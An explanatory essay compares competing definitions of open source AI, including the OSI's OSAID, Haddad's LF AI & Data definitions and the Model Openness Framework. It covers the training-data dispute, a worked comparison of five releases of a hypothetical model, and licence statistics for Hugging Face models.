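Mozilla endorsed the definition, though its *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* acknowledged that some people would disagree with how the definition treats training data. Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, said in the Open Source Initiative (2024) announcement that insisting on an "ideologically pristine kind of gold standard" could backfire. EleutherAI also endorsed the definition. Its support carries some weight because it publishes its own training data and had little to gain from a looser rule.

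The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for public benefit, also welcomed the definition. Its chief executive, Liv Marte Nordhaug, said the Alliance would build on it when updating its own standard. The OSI cites that standard as an example of one that may add requirements beyond those in the OSAID.

FOSS Force reported objections to the definition from Debian developers, and Amanda Brock, head of the British group OpenUK, said most of the senior open source engineers she had spoken to disagreed with the OSI's approach. Meta also rejected the definition, but it was defending its description of Llama as open source. Open Future points out that Llama's licence does not meet the OSI's conditions and that Meta gives no information about the training data.

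Open Future supported the definition but not the name. It would have preferred either several tiers, as in the MOF, or a different term for models whose data remains closed. On the forum, Karsten Wade had proposed the labels D+ and D− for models with and without open data. Zacchiroli also thought that the draft could be a good definition and that its main problem was the name. Two labels would probably have settled much of the dispute, since many of the critics had no objection to people publishing models without open data, but the OSI wanted a single yes-or-no answer.

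### From version 1.0 to the 2026 salons

The OSI separately addressed the wider problem of sharing data. In October 2024 it brought 18 specialists to Paris to discuss how to design, license and regulate training datasets, and Tarkowski (2025) turned their recommendations into a white paper.

Later descriptions of the definition put more emphasis on releasing the data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* that open source AI must provide the complete training data, or detailed information "when distribution isn't possible". On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness, to which the OSI had contributed. According to *Open source in the AI age*, a discussion on the forum of the EOLE legal conference, the vocabulary's open source category lets developers withhold training data only where sharing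 is legally or technically impossible. Like the FAQ page but unlike the clause, both versions require release by default and accept a description only as an exception.

The OSI has been discussing a revision since at least 2025. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) lists a talk the OSI gave on recommendations to its board for an updated version. In 2026 the OSI began a series of small meetings about the definition, described in Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). It scheduled the first for Raleigh on 21 October and the next for Barcelona on 27 October. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

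The Open Source Initiative (OSI) invites participants to discuss the future of the OSAID and to help set its priorities for research, policy and advocacy. These aims allow for a change to the data clause but don't commit the OSI to one. On 10 November, when the OSI published its account of the first salon, its website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.

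## Haddad's own definitions: do they complement the OSI's or compete with them?

Haddad published two definitions of his own in a post for LF AI & Data, where he was then general manager. He presents them as an extension of the MOF. He also describes the OSI as still working on its definition, so he wrote the post before the OSI released it on 28 October 2024.

### What Haddad wrote

Haddad's "open source AI model" consists of the architecture in source code form, the parameters, and "information about the data used to train the model". The developer must publish all of this under licences that let anyone use, study, share, sell and modify it without restriction. His "open science AI model" is an open source AI model whose developer also licenses whatever people need to reproduce a similar model, including all the source code and the training data.

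Haddad calls the OSI's work "invaluable" and his own focus "much narrower in scope". He does not describe the two efforts as either competing or complementary.

LF AI & Data expects its community model projects to meet the first definition. That would presumably cover the Open Model Initiative, an open model development group that joined LF AI & Data under Haddad. A foundation can set entry requirements for its own projects without disagreeing with the OSI. But Haddad also wanted a "common language" for researchers, developers and executives across open source AI, and the OSI was trying to supply one at the time.

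Hermoni and Edelsohn had already distinguished open source from open science on the foundation's website, after attending a workshop on the OSI's definition in December 2023. "Open Source AI does not mean Open Science," they wrote. In a table of what each of the four freedoms needs, they marked training code and training data "Don't Care" for all four. They compared training code to a programmer's build environment, on which open source definitions impose no conditions. In their view, the recipient of a model must be able to fine-tune it but need not be able to recreate it.

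Haddad asks for a little more, since he wants information about the data, but his first definition still omits training code. The omission looks deliberate, because Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation likewise said on the OSI's forum that the Class III components were enough. Leaving out the code makes sense if modifying a model means fine-tuning it, but less sense for engineers who want to repeat Heron's training.

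### The same people and the same list

One reason to call the two efforts complementary is that some people, such as Cailean Osborne, worked on both. In the Open Source Initiative's *Cailean Osborne*, an interview from the drafting period, he says he and his MOF colleagues were "chuffed" when the OSI adopted their list of components. He also thought the OSI's compromise on training data was "a reasonable halfway house".

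Ofer Hermoni, who wrote the earlier post with Edelsohn, says in his profile on the OSI's forum that he has been part of LF AI & Data since it began. He led education and outreach for its Generative AI Commons and joined the OSI's effort as part of that work. According to the Open Source Initiative, he explained how the MOF's list of components served as the basis for the OSAID at the Paris conference in June 2024. The two organisations also kept each other informed. For its meeting on 21 March 2024, the foundation's technical council scheduled fifteen minutes for news from the OSI and fifteen for Matt White's news from the Generative AI Commons (LF AI & Data, 2024).

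In its checklist for reviewing AI systems, the Open Source Initiative suggests treating its requirements as a threshold within the MOF's range of classes. A system's MOF class would describe how much its developer has released, and the threshold would determine whether that is enough to count as open source AI.

All this shows that the two groups cooperated, but not that they agreed on what to call the result. Osborne, for one, disliked the term "Open Source AI" when people specifically meant open models.

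### A model or a system

The definitions also arguably complement each other because Haddad defines a model, while the OSI defines an AI system, which may also include the software around the model. This would explain Haddad's remark about scope.

The final text of the OSAID weakens the argument, because the Open Source Initiative applies the same requirements to "a system, a model, weights and parameters, or other structural elements". It also requires "Open Source models" to come with the data information and code used to produce their parameters. Haddad wrote before this text was final, but since October 2024 there have been two definitions of an open source model, and only the OSI's requires training code.

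Both definitions accept a description of the training data in place of the data itself. The OSI specifies what the description must cover, whereas Haddad asks for "information" and sets no minimum, so a single paragraph might be enough.

### Five ways to release Heron

Suppose Heron's laboratory is choosing between five releases and describes its training data in as much detail as the OSI wants. Every licence in the table is open unless marked otherwise.

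| What the laboratory releases | MOF | OSAID | Haddad's open source AI model | Haddad's open science AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and full documentation, without training code | Class III | No | Yes | No |
| Everything except the training data | Class II | Yes, on the wording of the definition | Yes | No |
| Everything, but the training data has no licence | Class I | Yes | Yes | No |
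| Everything, but the licence on the parameters restricts use | No class | No | No | No |
| All code, parameters and data information, without evaluation results or a model card | No class | Yes | Yes | No |

Haddad's first definition and the OSAID disagree on only one of the five releases, the one without training code. The Open Source Initiative's checklist also requires the laboratory to publish its inference code and the code that prepared the data. This case is important because, according to White and colleagues, the norm is to release little more than the architecture and final parameters.

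If the laboratory withholds only the training data, a reviewer has to judge whether the data card, technical report and research paper describe the data well enough. The OSI admits that this part of its checklist is open to interpretation. The answer may also depend on why the laboratory withheld the data, because the OSI's FAQ sets a stricter rule. Under the MOF, the laboratory gets no extra credit for publishing its data preparation code, which counts only towards Class I.

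With unlicensed data, Heron reaches Class I because the MOF makes an exception for datasets. It should also pass the OSAID. The definition itself requires only a description of the data, which the laboratory has supplied, although the checklist calls for OSI-approved terms on datasets. Yet Heron is not an open science AI model by Haddad's definition, which requires a licence to the training data. This is odd because the MOF's name for Class I is "Open Science", and Haddad, who co-wrote the framework, calls his definitions "a natural evolution" of it.

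Restrictions on use rule Heron out everywhere, as they did BLOOM.

The last release, Heron, is the reverse of the first. The OSI's checklist makes evaluation results and model cards optional, since people can use and modify a model without them. The Linux Foundation's MOF requires both even in Class III, and White and colleagues write that a release with any Class III component missing "cannot be considered open under the MOF". So the OSI would accept Heron as open source, but the MOF would not class it as open at all. The laboratory could fix this in a few days by writing up its tests and a model card, a much smaller step than publishing training code it wanted to keep secret.

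So neither standard contains the other, and the OSI's picture of a bar laid over the classes is only roughly right, because no boundary between classes matches the bar. Even Class II isn't enough for the OSAID, because it does not require the code that cleaned and filtered the training data. Class I comes closest, since it covers all the code the OSI asks for as well as the data. The remaining differences are mostly procedural and concern licence approval. The MOF prefers open data and open content licences for parameters and documents, and White and colleagues note that the OSI had not approved licences of these types. The OSI says it will review such terms.

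Haddad's definition of an "open source AI model" is the loosest of the standards. Any model with an MOF class meets it, and so does almost any model that meets the OSAID. A possible exception is a model under a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms. The OSI allows such licences, but they conflict with Haddad's phrase "without restriction" if it is read literally. He probably did not intend to exclude them, since Linux itself has a copyleft licence.

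A developer who meets the OSI's definition also meets Haddad's. But a developer who calls a model open source because it meets only Haddad's is openwashing by the OSI's standard. The two definitions therefore compete over the name "open source", whatever Haddad intended. The conflict was avoidable, because the MOF already had a good name for a Class III release, "Open Model".

The AI Alliance, a coalition of AI developers and users, proposes a baseline for open source models similar to Haddad's: the parameters, the architecture code and a model card, under a permissive licence. It puts training code and datasets under open science. Its list of examples includes Llama, although Meta's licence restricts use. Haddad's definition would exclude Llama because of those restrictions, so his definition is stricter than the Alliance's practice.

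### Grades or a yes-or-no answer

OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, welcomed the OSAID mainly because it gives a yes-or-no answer. The group argues that the real test is whether people have the four freedoms, and that "introducing gradients of openness would undermine the actual test". On a graded scale, a company whose licence forbids some uses could still claim a high score.

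This objection largely fails against the MOF, because the framework's licence check is itself a yes-or-no test. Haddad's two definitions are also yes-or-no tests, but they set a second threshold under nearly the same name as the OSI's definition. That may be more confusing than a scale, since people are unlikely to mistake a score for a yes.

The European Open Source AI Index rates openness on a scale. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run it, argue that some systems are more open than others and that openness has several elements. They compare it to press freedom, which is scored in the World Press Freedom Index using political, legal and cultural measures. A single label would hide that Meta publishes little of Llama beyond the parameters, while Ai2 publishes far more of OLMo.

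But a ranking can also hide whether a model meets the OSI's definition. In August 2026 the index placed OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper directly above Google's T5. T5 passed the OSI's trial, whereas Whisper, as Sam Johnston describes it, does not meet the definition. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld themselves resort to a yes-or-no judgement when they say of Llama and OLMo that both claim to be open source and "Only one of them is."

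Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes a paper in Communications of the ACM that assesses data, code, parameters and documentation separately, without combining them into a total score. The paper came out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts, and it doesn't set one correct level of openness for every system. According to the paper, a model's safety can't be judged from its parameters alone because it depends on the surrounding system, including moderation and safeguards. Leaving out a total score avoids a misleading ranking, but the framework also has no threshold for deciding whether a developer should call a model open source.

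Mozilla evidently sees no conflict between the two approaches. It endorsed the OSAID and credited the OSI with looking beyond the parameters to other components, documentation and licences, as that meeting had recommended. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) similarly want to complement the OSI's definition rather than replace it, although they find a choice between open and closed too limiting for AI systems, which have many parts. They count the MOF among the less binary approaches, but Haddad and his co-authors deny that the framework measures degrees of openness.

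The best argument for a yes-or-no test comes from the law. The European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some of its documentation duties, and Osborne gave this as a reason for defining the term precisely. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* calls the OSI's approach "take it or leave it" and favors tiers like those of the MOF, because it predicts that only a subset of AI projects will meet the OSAID. But an exemption either applies or it doesn't, so a regulator using tiers would still have to decide which tier was high enough, drawing a line much as the OSI did. A hospital choosing a model, by contrast, would get more help from a list of what each developer released than from a score or a label.

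### How many "open" models qualify

Most models that people call open would fail all of these tests on the licence alone. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University searched Hugging Face for the words "open" and "open source" and collected data on about 20,000 models. He presented the results in a talk published as the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Nearly 60 per cent of the models labelled "open" had no licence. About 23 per cent used Apache 2.0, followed by MIT. Toscano warns that the search also picked up models that didn't belong, so the percentages are rough.

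That leaves at most about four in ten models that could meet any of the standards. The share without a licence is only slightly lower than the share White and colleagues cite for Hugging Face as a whole. The two counts come from different samples, but developers who use the word "open" seem only slightly more careful about licences than other developers.

Toscano also found more developers writing their own licences. These often use the language of the four freedoms but restrict some of those freedoms. One Qwen licence limits use in products with more than 100 million active users. The licences for DeepSeek and Grok refer to acceptable use policies, often on a separate web page that the developer can change after people have started using the model.

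Among well-known models, missing information is a bigger problem than licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the OSI's definition asks for, so on that finding none of them meets the OSAID. Mozilla seems to have confused the OSI's two definitions, because the notes to its comparison list the ten conditions of the software definition, which do not cover training data. This does not change the finding about data, but that finding applies only to prominent releases. The same publication praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's parameters, data and training code, so that model was evidently not among the sixteen.

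According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have an OSI-approved licence. The OSI cautions that this doesn't mean they meet its definition. It also reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all Hugging Face downloads, so a few developers strongly influence what people understand by "open".
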